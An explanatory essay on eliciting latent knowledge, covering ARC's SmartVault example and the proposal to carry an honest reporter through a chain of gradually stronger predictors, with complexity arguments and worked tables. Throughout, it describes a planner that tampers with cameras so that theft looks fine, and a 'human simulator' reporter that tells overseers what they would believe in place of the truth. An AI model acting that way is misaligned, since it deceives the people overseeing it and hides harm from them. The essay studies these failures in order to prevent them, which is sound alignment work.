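# Carrying human concepts into stronger AI models through a chain of intermediate predictors

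## The problem of translating a predictor's knowledge into human concepts

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that people cannot check. Much of the difficulty is translation. A model that predicts the world well may represent it in terms that no human uses, so someone has to work out which parts of its internal state correspond to ordinary concepts such as "the diamond is in the room". One proposal is to start with a model simple enough that people can trust the translation, then extend it through a chain of successively stronger models until it reaches one that outperforms humans.

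The standard statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote in December 2021 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that does mostly theoretical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers had raised similar problems for about a decade before. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning a map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

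### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. Coordinating the actuators is too complicated for the owner to do by hand, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. People watch predicted footage and rate how good the outcome looks, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

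This loop judges plans only by what the camera would show. Suppose the search finds a plan in which a thief takes the diamond, but the camera has been tampered with and still shows it safe on its pedestal. The predicted footage looks perfect, so the plan gets a high rating and the system carries it out. Extra cameras help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A capable enough planner might get around any given set of sensors, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is already in a bad position.

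The predictor, though, had to forecast the footage correctly. To predict that the footage will still show a diamond after the camera has stopped showing the real room, its computation must somehow reflect the tampering, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, only informal criteria for recognising clear cases. Roughly, a model clearly knows a fact when some feature of its computation tracks that fact and this tracking improves its predictions.

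The obvious remedy is to ask the predictor through a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A "no" is enough for the owner to reject the plan, even without an explanation of how the theft worked. To get training data, people could let a weak AI run the vault, so that everything that happens, including clumsy attempts at tampering, is obvious from the footage and the actions. They would label the cases they are sure of, train the reporter on those labels, and hope that it still answers honestly when the plans become too complicated for anyone to label.

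### Two reporters with the same score

To show how that hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues specify how the predictor and the human each reason. In their test case both use a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that B depends on A. For every variable the net gives the probability of each value given the values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), and multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

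$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents}(x_i))$$

A variable can be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on a wire. Running the net forwards is easy, since it only requires starting at the top and drawing each value in turn. Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of all the others. This can be extremely hard because it amounts to finding the best explanation of the observations.

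The predictor takes the early footage and the actions as given, infers the other variables in its own net, and predicts the later footage from them. The human has a different net. A person labelling an example sees all the footage and the actions, infers the remaining variables in the human net, and answers using the variables the question is about.

A direct translator is a reporter that computes the value of each human variable from what the predictor has inferred. This relies on the assumption that every human concept corresponds to some function of the predictor's state. A human simulator extracts only the footage and actions, a small part of that state, and runs human inference on them to give the answer a person would have given. Let $z$ be the predictor's state, $v(z)$ the footage and actions it contains, $T$ the translation into human variables and $H$ human inference. The direct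 translator answers from $T(z)$ and the human simulator from $H(v(z))$.

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's write-up of a 2022 contest for solutions, illustrates the difference with two worlds that look identical on camera. The question in both is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
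| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond on pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | Diamond on pedestal | "Yes" | "No" |

Nobody watching the footage could label the theft correctly, so cases like it never enter the training set with the correct label. In the cases that do enter, what a person would believe matches what is true, so $T(z)$ and $H(v(z))$ give the same answers and have the same loss. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, therefore has no basis for favouring one over the other. Occasional confident mistakes by the labellers make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly.

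Better training data can expose more tampering, but some can still go undetected. Christiano and colleagues consider having the person who planned the tampering label the data, and giving labellers AI assistance to improve their understanding. In each case, they can describe a simulator of the better-informed human that matches all the labels but misses tampering that exploits something even that human doesn't understand. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that no training strategy indifferent between robustly capable agents produces an honest one with certainty, even when the evaluators never err in training. The proof assumes that developers and agent already share one set of variables, so honest and dishonest models can apparently score equally well even without a mismatch of concepts. A training procedure that favours honesty therefore probably has to rely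 on something other than the scores.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under varying qualities of oversight, still uses the two terms to state the problem. ARC itself, however, has since turned to estimating a model's behaviour from its weights, as one of its researchers explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

### Why an unlikely counterexample counts

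Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks don't reason by inference in one tidy Bayes net. They use the example anyway because their method is a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail, in this case one where the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets. The builder says what the ideal reporter would do there, and the breaker answers with a bad reporter that training could find instead. The builder may object that the scenario makes no sense and demand more detail. Even an improbable scenario, if it holds up, is a worst-case counterexample that rules out the strategy.

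The main reason for this harsh rule is the fear that a method could work on human-level AI but break down soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent another. The rule is also convenient, since researchers can test a strategy on paper much faster than they can build it. Christiano and colleagues expect a messy real model to do something like Bayes net inference at least some of the time, and they would find it strange if a method failed on the simple case but worked on the messy one.

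A failure story can describe a strange scenario as long as the scenario is possible. In his essay *My research methodology*, Christiano gives up a version of one of his own failure stories for this reason. In that version, an AI predicts the world by simulating its low-level physics in detail, but no computer can run such a simulation of a world that contains the computer. He keeps a weaker version, in which the AI's model is merely lower-level than the human's or simply alien, because the objection doesn't apply to it.

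A counterexample of this kind shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail on the models people actually train. Christiano and colleagues say that if someone handed them a powerful AI with very little time to prepare, they would combine several of the methods for which they had just found counterexamples.

### When the concepts do not match

An ontology, in this literature, is the set of concepts and relations in which a person or a model represents the world. In the SmartVault example, the human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a variable for each position (x, y, z) in space, recording what is at that point. Translation is easy enough in this case, because one can search the positions for the diamond and check which of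 the human net's values its coordinates fall under.

Translation is easy in this example partly because the predictor still recognises diamonds. If its variables described only particles, the translator would also have to specify which arrangements of particles count as a diamond, a pedestal or a room. Matching the predictor's variables to human concepts is called ontology identification. ARC treats it as a special case of ELK in which the predictor does something like inference in an unfamiliar probabilistic model. ARC says it does not know whether this case makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

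Christiano and colleagues doubt that real models will differ from people as cleanly as particle physics differs from common sense. They worry most about a messy mismatch, where the model's internals capture real regularities but aren't a higher-level or lower-level version of anything humans have words for. They also think large language models may mostly use human concepts, and that people may just not have found those concepts in the models yet.

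ARC avoids most of the philosophical problems here by requiring less of the reporter. A reporter fails only if it gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a straightforward question about the world, when the model understands the question and knows the answer is wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly theft, but ARC doesn't require the reporter to decide whether replacing the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years is theft too.

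A question can have a clear answer even when the predictor's ontology is very different from the human one. For example, a predictor might represent only constantly changing fields, and a person might ask whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The answer should be yes, even though the predictor may not represent any single object that persists from one minute to the next. If someone had secretly replaced the chair with an identical one, "it's the same chair, nothing has happened to it" would be false, and the reporter should not say it. ARC hopes that answers to such straightforward questions are enough for safety, because in a world that is going well, it should never be a borderline question whether people are alive and healthy.

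### Why a penalty on complexity fails in one jump

If the two reporters make equally few errors, training can still separate them by penalising complexity, roughly the amount of information needed to specify a reporter. This favours the simpler reporter, which at first sight ought to be the direct translator. The translator needs only a recipe for each concept, while the human simulator has to contain the entire human model of the world, including how all its concepts relate to one another, plus an inference procedure and a way of extracting the footage. Training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, can increase the translator's advantage, because it then needs recipes for only a few concepts and the simulator still needs the whole human model.

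Let $C_H$ be the complexity of the human simulator and $C_T(M)$ the complexity of the direct translator for a predictor $M$. The human's model determines $C_H$, so it stays roughly the same for a bigger predictor. But $C_T(M)$ can grow with the predictor, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on that growth. While the predictor is small, $C_T(M) < C_H$ and the complexity penalty selects the direct translator. Once the predictor is large enough, $C_T(M)$ can exceed $C_H$, in which case the penalty selects the human simulator.

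They illustrate the growth with a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room. If the predictor models the world as rigid bodies, the definition of "a person" in those terms is fairly short. If the rigid bodies are made of molecules, the molecules of atoms, and the atoms of fields, the function from the predictor's variables to the human's may get longer with each layer, even though the question stays the same. They admit that the example isn't realistic and that layers can't be added forever, since the physical world has only finite complexity. They give a more exact version in Conway's Game of Life, a simple world of cells on a grid. The argument needs only a mismatch that makes translation longer than a description of how humans think, and it's at least plausible that translation is already quite complex for the tangled internals of existing networks. The predictor may also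 contain a good model of people, which a human simulator could reuse instead of carrying its own. That would make the simulator simpler still, though the counterexample doesn't depend on it.

Penalising computation time works somewhat better than penalising complexity. A direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, and this saving might grow with the predictor. But if the inference problems in the training data are easy for someone with the human's model, the simulator's running time stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator's can keep increasing. ARC leaves open whether a dataset of sufficiently hard problems could give the translator a lasting advantage.

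All of these comparisons are between two reporters built from scratch for one large predictor, so the direct translator is penalized at once for the whole distance between the human's concepts and the predictor's. For a small enough predictor, that penalty is small and may well favor the honest reporter. Several entrants to the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed starting with such a predictor and training a sequence of reporters for successively more powerful ones. It is an open question whether many small steps, each short enough that adjusting an honest translation is penalized less than abandoning it, can cover a distance that one large step cannot.

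## How the chain is built and what passes from one model to the next

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the pair Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas won prizes in the 2022 contest for proposing such a sequence of reporters. In the Alignment Research Center's summary, the predictors $M_1, \dots, M_N$ grow gradually more complex, and each $M_k$ has its own reporter $R_k$. Training penalises the complexity of the difference between each reporter and the one before it, rather than the complexity of the last reporter itself.

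Write $L(R)$ for a reporter's error on the questions people can label, $C(R)$ for the information needed to specify it from nothing, and $C(R \mid R_k)$ for the information needed to specify it when $R_k$ is already at hand. Training in one jump minimises $L(R) + \lambda C(R)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The chain replaces the second term:

```
train a weak predictor M[1]
R[1] = the reporter R for M[1] with the lowest  L(R) + λ·C(R)
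for k = 1 to N-1:
    train a slightly stronger predictor M[k+1]
    R[k+1] = the reporter R for M[k+1] with the lowest  L(R) + λ·C(R | R[k])
return R[N]
```

ARC leaves open how to measure the difference. Counting the bits needed to describe it works for a theoretical argument, but in practice someone would more likely measure how far the reporter's weights have moved. The two measures can disagree, because a short instruction can change many weights.

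The rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), required only that an entry survive every counterexample published so far, so winning a prize did not mean that ARC thought the scheme would work. Those counterexamples assume that the direct translation is very complex to specify and that the human model is far simpler than the predictor. In the chain scheme, both assumptions are accepted for $M_N$ but not for $M_1$, and the scheme relies on no single step covering too much of the distance in between. ARC also wrote in the rules that the loss probably has to include something about the model's structure. The penalty on differences is a term of that kind, because two reporters with identical answers can lie at very different distances from $R_k$.

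### The first link

The chain depends heavily on $R_1$ because the penalty preserves whatever the chain starts with, so a chain that begins with a human simulator will probably end with one. If $R_1$ is a simulator, $R_2$ can be one too with almost no penalty, because the human model and the inference procedure stay the same and only the part that extracts the footage from the predictor's state has to change. By contrast, a direct translator has to change wherever the new predictor represents something differently.

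The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that $M_1$ is simple enough for the penalty to favour a direct translator. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, such a predictor might include a diamond among its basic objects and represent their properties as stable over time. A reporter for that predictor can answer "Is the diamond in the room?" by looking up one object's location.

The first predictor, $M_1$, has to be simple in the sense that the translation from it is short. A short description of the predictor doesn't guarantee this. ARC's list of counterexamples includes a very large predictor with a very short description, as when a few physical laws specify an enormous simulation, and the translation from it may still be long. A small network or a small training budget doesn't guarantee a short translation either. $M_1$ also has to have the concept, even though it must be weak.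 A small network might forecast footage from regularities in the pixels, with nothing inside it that corresponds to a diamond, and then there is nothing to translate.

People can check $R_1$ in ways they can't check $R_N$. For example, they can ask whoever planned a trick what really happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking for them. The operator builds a plan around vulnerability 9, while an observer who happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the case wrong, and the operator's correct label reveals the error. A reporter that simulates a better-informed human could still match such labels and miss flaws that no human understands, but a weak predictor presumably models few of those.

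But the same weakness makes it hard to tell from the answers which reporter training has produced. If $M_1$ contains almost no information that the best-informed human lacks, a simulator of that human and a direct translator will agree on almost every question anyone can ask. The difference matters only further up the chain, when it is too late to look for it. Evidence about $R_1$ therefore has to come from how it works. For example, someone could alter the part of $M_1$'s state that holds the diamond's location, leave the predicted footage alone, and see whether the answer changes. ARC considered such interventions for large predictors and found them unreliable when an answer doesn't depend on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. A predictor with a ready-made diamond object would avoid that difficulty.

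### Separate models or checkpoints of one run

The predictors could be separate models of increasing size, each trained from scratch, or successive checkpoints (saved copies) of a single training run. ARC relates the chain to an optimistic view that it says is common among machine-learning researchers. On this view, a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because small updates are enough to keep it honest and switching to dishonesty would take a bigger one. That view is about a single run, so a chain of checkpoints matches it more closely than a chain of separate models.

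Checkpoints share an architecture, which is a large practical advantage. The state has the same number of coordinates throughout, and a coordinate that tracks the diamond's location at one checkpoint probably still tracks it a few updates later. The old reporter runs on the new checkpoint without modification, and because all reporters have the same number of weights, the difference between two of them can be measured by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Successive checkpoints can be as little as one update apart.

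Two models trained separately may store the same fact in different places or in different forms, even if they forecast equally well. If they differ in size, $R_k$ can't accept the state of $M_{k+1}$ as input. "A simple difference between reporters" is therefore meaningful only if something connects the two state spaces.

An advantage of a separate $M_1$ is that it can be small enough for people to examine in detail. An early checkpoint of a huge network predicts poorly but still uses as many weights as the final network, so direct translation may not be simple there. A compromise would be to copy the weights of $M_k$ into a larger network and continue training, which keeps some of the old coordinates and still lets the chain start with a small model.

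### What a step can pass up

One way to connect the models is to learn a map $A$ from the new model's state to the old one's and then use the old reporter unchanged. Let $z_k(x)$ be the state of $M_k$ on input $x$. The new reporter is

$$R_{k+1}(z) = R_k(A(z)),$$

and training chooses $A$ to make $\lVert A(z_{k+1}(x)) - z_k(x) \rVert^2$ small on average. This needs no human labels, so any footage that both models can process will serve as training data.

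The map $A$ can express only what the old model's state can represent. If $M_k$ cannot represent a certain kind of tampering, then no value of $A(z)$ represents it either, and $R_k$ receives no information about it. Information can also be lost when $M_k$ is able to represent it. Suppose a thief uses a hack that $M_{k+1}$ detects but $M_k$ does not. $M_k$ can represent an absent diamond, but on this footage it computed a state in which the diamond is on its pedestal, and the training rewards $A$ for reproducing that mistake.

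This is in effect the original problem again, with $M_k$ in place of the human. The map could translate the information in $M_{k+1}$'s state into $M_k$'s terms, or it could extract the footage from that state and rerun $M_k$ on it. The rerun fits every training example perfectly, and its complexity depends only on $M_k$. The problem is easier in some ways than the original, because $M_k$ is a program and its entire state is available as a target, whereas a human labeller gives only a few answers. The builder can also leave out inputs on which $M_k$'s forecasts turned out wrong. This removes many bad targets, but the translation and the rerun still agree on the remaining inputs.

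ARC describes adapting or updating the old reporter, which is closer to making a small edit. Training starts from $R_k$, connects it to the new predictor, and changes it only as far as the human labels justify. A change that lowers the error on those labels by $\delta$ and takes $c$ bits to describe is worth making only if $\delta > \lambda c$.

The edited reporter can read all of $z_{k+1}$, but the objective gives no credit for translating things that people can't label. If $M_{k+1}$ has learned to represent a form of tampering that no labeller recognises, translating that representation has $\delta = 0$ and a positive penalty. Training therefore leaves the translation out, and the reporter keeps reading the old variables, which $M_{k+1}$ may no longer keep up to date in such cases. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't clearly help, because a heavier penalty makes this omission more likely and a lighter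 one makes it easier for training to replace the translator with a simulator.

The remaining option is to pass only answers from one reporter to the next. The builder runs $R_k$ on a large collection of cases and uses its answers as training labels for $R_{k+1}$. This works between any two architectures, and $R_k$ may be able to label cases that people can't. But the labels include nothing about how $R_k$ reached its answers, so the new reporter can learn to imitate the old one, including its errors.

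Suppose, for example, that $R_k$ answers 98 questions in 100 correctly, and both of its errors involve footage filmed through a mirror. A new reporter that answers truthfully matches 98 of the labels, while one that predicts $R_k$'s answers matches all 100. The better $M_{k+1}$ is at recognising mirrors, the easier this imitation becomes, so the knowledge that the step was supposed to add helps the new reporter copy $R_k$'s errors instead of correcting them. Errors without a pattern do less harm because the new reporter can't predict them. But $R_k$ is a fixed program that always gives the same answer to the same question, so its errors are more likely to have a pattern than those of a tired human.

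Tagging each label with the reporter that produced it, and then asking for the answers of a later, better reporter, would probably not fix this. ARC examined a similar idea for human judges. The idea was to train a model on the verdicts of increasingly careful overseers $H(1), \dots, H(N)$ and hope that it generalises to the truth. The model might instead learn to predict a more careful but still fallible overseer beyond $H(N)$. With tags, it would probably learn how the verdicts depend on the tag, and then behave badly when given a tag that never occurred in training. Tagged answers from $R_1$ to $R_k$ would have the same problem.

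### Training on answers alone

The theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) is directly relevant to this danger of imitation. In its setting, an agent answers a question about one named variable, and an evaluator rewards the answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An honest answer is the value that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on each of them.

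A training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents if, for all the developers know, it may output any of them. If the evaluator's best guess is right on all the training distributions but wrong on at least one distribution outside them, such a strategy may output an agent that reports the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. This is because rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator make the same answers optimal on the training distributions, but different answers optimal outside them. An agent that pursues agreement everywhere is therefore still robustly capable in training.

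Besides a shared set of variables, the theorem assumes that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes and that every question picks out its variable unambiguously. It also assumes that the evaluator reasons with a correct model of the world, which the paper calls overly optimistic. The result shows only what may happen and gives no probability that training produces the imitator.

A companion theorem drops the assumption that the evaluator is flawless and shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict, given what the agent observes, differs from its best guess about the truth. For a yes-or-no question that the new predictor can settle with certainty, this happens when the predictor can recognise a class of cases in which the evaluator is wrong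 more than half the time. The theorem holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, provided that the best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed and that the decision does not affect any other variable that the reward depends on.

These results apply to passing up answers as labels, as long as the new reporter is selected only for agreeing with the labels. The old reporter is the evaluator. If it is flawless on the training cases but fallible elsewhere, the new reporter may learn to imitate it. If its errors are learnable, no honest reporter gets the top score. The theorems assume shared variables, and that assumption doesn't hold in a chain meant to cross between ontologies, so strictly speaking they describe an easier problem. A mismatch of concepts probably wouldn't make imitation less of a danger, though.

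The main theorem doesn't apply to the small edit, because with a penalty on distance from $R_k$, training no longer treats reporters with equal scores alike. This doesn't show that the penalty favours the honest reporter. The companion theorem still matters, since it doesn't depend on equal scores being treated alike. If the people labelling the data make learnable mistakes, an honest reporter scores below the maximum, so the penalty has to be large enough to make up the difference, and a $\lambda$ that only breaks ties is too small.

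Neither theorem strictly covers the state map, because nobody scores its answers in training. The idea behind the main proof still applies if we treat each variable of $M_k$ as a question and $M_k$ as the evaluator. Translating into $M_k$'s terms and predicting $M_k$'s state are then two goals with the same optimum wherever $M_k$ is right. If matching the old state is the only criterion, nothing in training favors one over the other.

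### From easy cases to hard ones

Whatever one model passes to the next, people can label only the cases they can judge, and the reporter has to be right about harder ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of generalisation on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Its easy-to-hard method trains a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then uses the probe to judge much harder statements. The paper compares this method with unsupervised ones, which look for a true/false distinction in the hard cases without labels.

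One of the hard tasks was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The score was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. The easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller. An unsupervised method scored 0.75 on the smaller model with balanced data, so the model held usable information that the probe had missed. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method got above 0.75 on either model. The evidence is only one task and two models, but it's mildly encouraging that the stronger model was easier to read, since the worst-case argument assumes that translation gets harder as predictors improve.

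Other results were worse. When the researchers picked one solution at random from each pair of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with it, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Odd punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. This pattern is worrying for a reporter because "somebody believes this" is close to what a human simulator reports. With statements by politicians and other public figures, most methods tracked political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when prompted about accuracy.

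Canavan and colleagues also mixed the mathematics with political value judgements that have no agreed true or false answer. Ideally a method would have high confidence on the mathematics and low confidence on the politics. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them were about as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics. When answers are passed up as labels, the obvious safeguard is to keep only those $R_k$ gives with high confidence, much as human labellers keep only the cases they are sure of. This safeguard lets guesses through if the reporter's confidence doesn't drop on questions its predictor can't answer.

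The experiments read each model separately and never carried a reporter from the smaller model to the larger one. They also left out fine-tuning and methods in which a strong model learns from a weak one's labels. So they tested how far a reporter generalizes beyond its labelled cases, which every step of the chain requires, but not the transfer from one model to the next.

### What the chain costs

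Christiano and colleagues want a solution that takes only a small amount more computation than training the same predictor without one. A chain of separate models has to pay for every predictor along the way. If training compute grows by a factor $g$ at each step and the top model costs $C_N$, a long chain costs

$$C_N\left(1 + \frac{1}{g} + \frac{1}{g^2} + \cdots\right) = \frac{g}{g-1}\,C_N.$$

A climb by a factor of a million takes $\log 10^6 / \log g$ steps.

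| Growth in compute per step | Cost of all predictors, with the top model as 1 | Steps for a millionfold climb |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | about 20 |
| 1.1 | 11 | about 145 |

These figures exclude the reporters' compute. The overhead is $1/(g-1)$ of the top model's compute, so a builder who will accept only 5% extra needs $g = 21$ and reaches a millionfold increase in five steps. Those steps may be too large, because the compute ratio is a poor guide to how much the predictor's ontology changes.

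The last few models use nearly all the compute, so small steps at the bottom of the chain add little. A builder could use $g = 1.1$ until the predictors reach a thousandth of the top model's compute, which takes about 73 steps, and then make three tenfold jumps. The whole chain would use about 1.12 times the top model's compute. But the large jumps would then come at the strong end of the chain, where people can check the least and translation is likely to be hardest.

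Checkpoints avoid most of this extra compute, because the builder trains the top predictor only once and would have trained it anyway. The builder still has to update a reporter at each checkpoint, and closely spaced checkpoints give errors more chances to add up. A single run also can't supply the whole chain. In a run of a million equal updates, the model that has used a millionth of the compute has had one update and has learned practically nothing. A trusted $M_1$ would therefore probably have to be a separate small model, which would add only 0.1% to the total if it used a thousandth of the top model's compute. The builder would then have to transfer its reporter to an early checkpoint of the main run. The old reporter can't simply run on the new state, because the two models have unrelated weights even if they forecast equally well.

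## Why a small gap might make each step easier

A chain is worthwhile only if an honest reporter usually stays honest from one predictor to the next. The Alignment Research Center gives an intuitive reason to expect this. Turning a direct translator into a human simulator always adds at least a constant amount of complexity, so if two predictors are similar enough, updating the translator should be easier than turning it into a simulator.

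### The argument premise by premise

Let $T_k$ be the direct translator for predictor $M_k$, and $H_k$ the human simulator for the same predictor. The argument needs four premises:

1. The first reporter is a direct translator, so $R_1 = T_1$.
2. At every step, $T_{k+1}$ and $H_{k+1}$ make equally few errors on the labelled questions, which leaves the choice to the penalty.
3. The cost of the update, $C(T_{k+1} \mid T_k)$, becomes as small as the builder likes once the gap between the predictors is small enough.
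4. The cost of the switch, $C(H_{k+1} \mid T_k)$, is at least $s$, where $s$ is the same positive number at every step.

The builder then spaces the predictors so closely that every update incurs a penalty below $s$. Since $R_1$ is a direct translator, the penalty selects a direct translator for $R_2$, and the same reasoning applies at each step up to $R_N$.

Updating the reporter $T_k$ to work with $M_{k+1}$ plausibly takes little change, because most of the translation carries over. If $M_{k+1}$ differs from $M_k$ only in how it stores positions, the reporter has to change the part that reads positions and can keep the rest, including what counts as a diamond or a room. Switching to a simulator plausibly takes a fixed amount of change, however similar the two predictors are, because a simulator needs an account of how a person gets from footage to a belief, and $T_k$ doesn't contain one.

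The number $s$ must be fixed before the builder chooses the gaps. If $s$ also shrank as the predictors got closer together or stronger, small gaps would guarantee nothing. The update shrinks with the gap only if the slightly better predictor doesn't represent the world in an entirely new way. The argument also compares only two candidates, so it doesn't rule out a reporter that skips part of the update because no label depends on that part, and a small gap doesn't prevent this.

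### A worked example

Suppose a direct translator for $M_1$ has a complexity of 20, in arbitrary units, and that this rises by 20 with each later predictor, while a human simulator's complexity is always 100. Both fit the labels equally well.

| Predictor | Translator from nothing | Simulator from nothing | Updating the previous translator | Replacing it with a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 20 | 100 | – | – |
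| $M_4$ | 80 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| $M_5$ | 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| $M_6$ | 120 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| $M_{10}$ | 200 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

If the builder trains a reporter for $M_{10}$ in one jump, training favors the simulator, which has a complexity of 100 against the translator's 200. In a chain, training favors the translator at $M_1$, where the comparison is 20 against 100, and again at each of the nine later steps, where the translator's update also adds only 20. The first translator and its nine updates still add up to 200, so the final translator is no simpler, but training never compares that total with the simulator's 100.

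This works only if the penalty measures complexity relative to the previous reporter. A builder who trains all ten predictors but penalises each reporter's total complexity gains nothing, because the simulator ties at $M_5$ and has the lower penalty from $M_6$ onwards. This mistake is easy to make. The complexity penalty that Christiano and colleagues write out in code is the squared size of the reporter's weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which pulls the reporter towards zero. A chain needs something like $\lVert\theta - \theta_k\rVert^2$, which pulls it towards the weights of $R_k$.

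The margin of 80 units at each step also leaves some room for labelling mistakes, which favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, training can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. A small update probably needs fewer examples than a whole reporter, so a chain may tolerate a higher error rate at each step. They also suggest looking for the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter's answers in confusing situations, then carefully relabelling or discarding them. This is a reasonable repair when the penalty already favours honesty and only a few bad labels work against it.

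### What gradient descent does from the old reporter

Researchers can estimate complexity relative to an existing model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target performance, and estimates how much shorter that program becomes when it can use a pretrained language model. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from pretrained models. So a change can take very little information to specify given an existing model, even if building the whole system from scratch would take an enormous amount. However, none of these programs carried a reporter from one predictor to another.

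Gradient descent doesn't minimise program length, so the chain also depends on whether training that starts from $R_k$ tends to end near $R_k$. In one simple case it provably does. Take a linear reporter with more weights than training examples, put the training inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in $y$, and minimise squared error. If some weights fit every label exactly, gradient descent with a small enough step size ends at

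$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + X^{+}(y - X\theta_k),$$

where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$. Of all the weights that fit the labels, these are the closest to the starting point, because each update is a combination of the training inputs and never moves the weights in any other direction. Deep networks come with no such guarantee.

For real networks, the evidence mostly concerns how far a model's outputs move. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as the probabilities become more different. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned language models on school mathematics with a wide range of settings, and most runs stayed within a KL divergence of 0.3 per token from the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on a new task using either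 reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning tended to find the solution closest in KL to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning could end up arbitrarily far away.

Training a reporter on human labels is closer to supervised training, the less reassuring of the two methods. But supervised training doesn't always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a simplified setting with bell curves, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised training can cause less forgetting if the starting distribution has a single peak, while reinforcement learning causes less if it has several.

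This evidence has a bigger problem when applied to the chain. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task, and on the cases people can label, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers. Their KL from $R_k$ is then also the same, so preferring the smallest KL doesn't favor either one. The builder could measure KL on cases nobody can label, with the answers of $R_k$ as the reference, but that would penalize the new reporter for departing from the old one's mistakes.

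The path training takes may matter more than the total change it requires. Just after the builder connects $R_k$ to $M_{k+1}$, the reporter's errors come from variables it misreads, and correcting any one of them lowers the loss immediately. A simulator built from scratch lowers the loss only when its model of the human, its inference procedure and its reading of the footage all work together, so gradient descent is unlikely to start building one. This is a guess about training dynamics, but if it's right, training would be less likely to replace the translator with a simulator than the size of the changes suggests. This advantage would disappear if the predictor already contained a working model of people, because the reporter would then only need to connect to it.

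### When switching gets cheaper

The example assumed that a simulator requires 100 units of information at every step. But a stronger predictor is usually better at predicting people, and a simulator that reuses the predictor's model of people needs less additional information as that model improves. The switch then requires only enough information to find the right part of the predictor, give it the footage and read off what a person would believe.

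Suppose the switching cost falls linearly from 100 at the first step ($M_1$ to $M_2$) to 15 at the eighth ($M_8$ to $M_9$). Updating the translator still costs 20.

| Step | Updating the translator | Switching to a simulator | What the penalty selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | Direct translator |
| 4 | 20 | 64 | Direct translator |
| 7 | 20 | 27 | Direct translator |
| 8 | 20 | 15 | Human simulator |

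The chain works for seven steps and fails at the eighth. The failure is hard to undo because, at the ninth step, keeping the simulator requires specifying very little, while returning to honest answers could require specifying most of a 200-unit translator at once.

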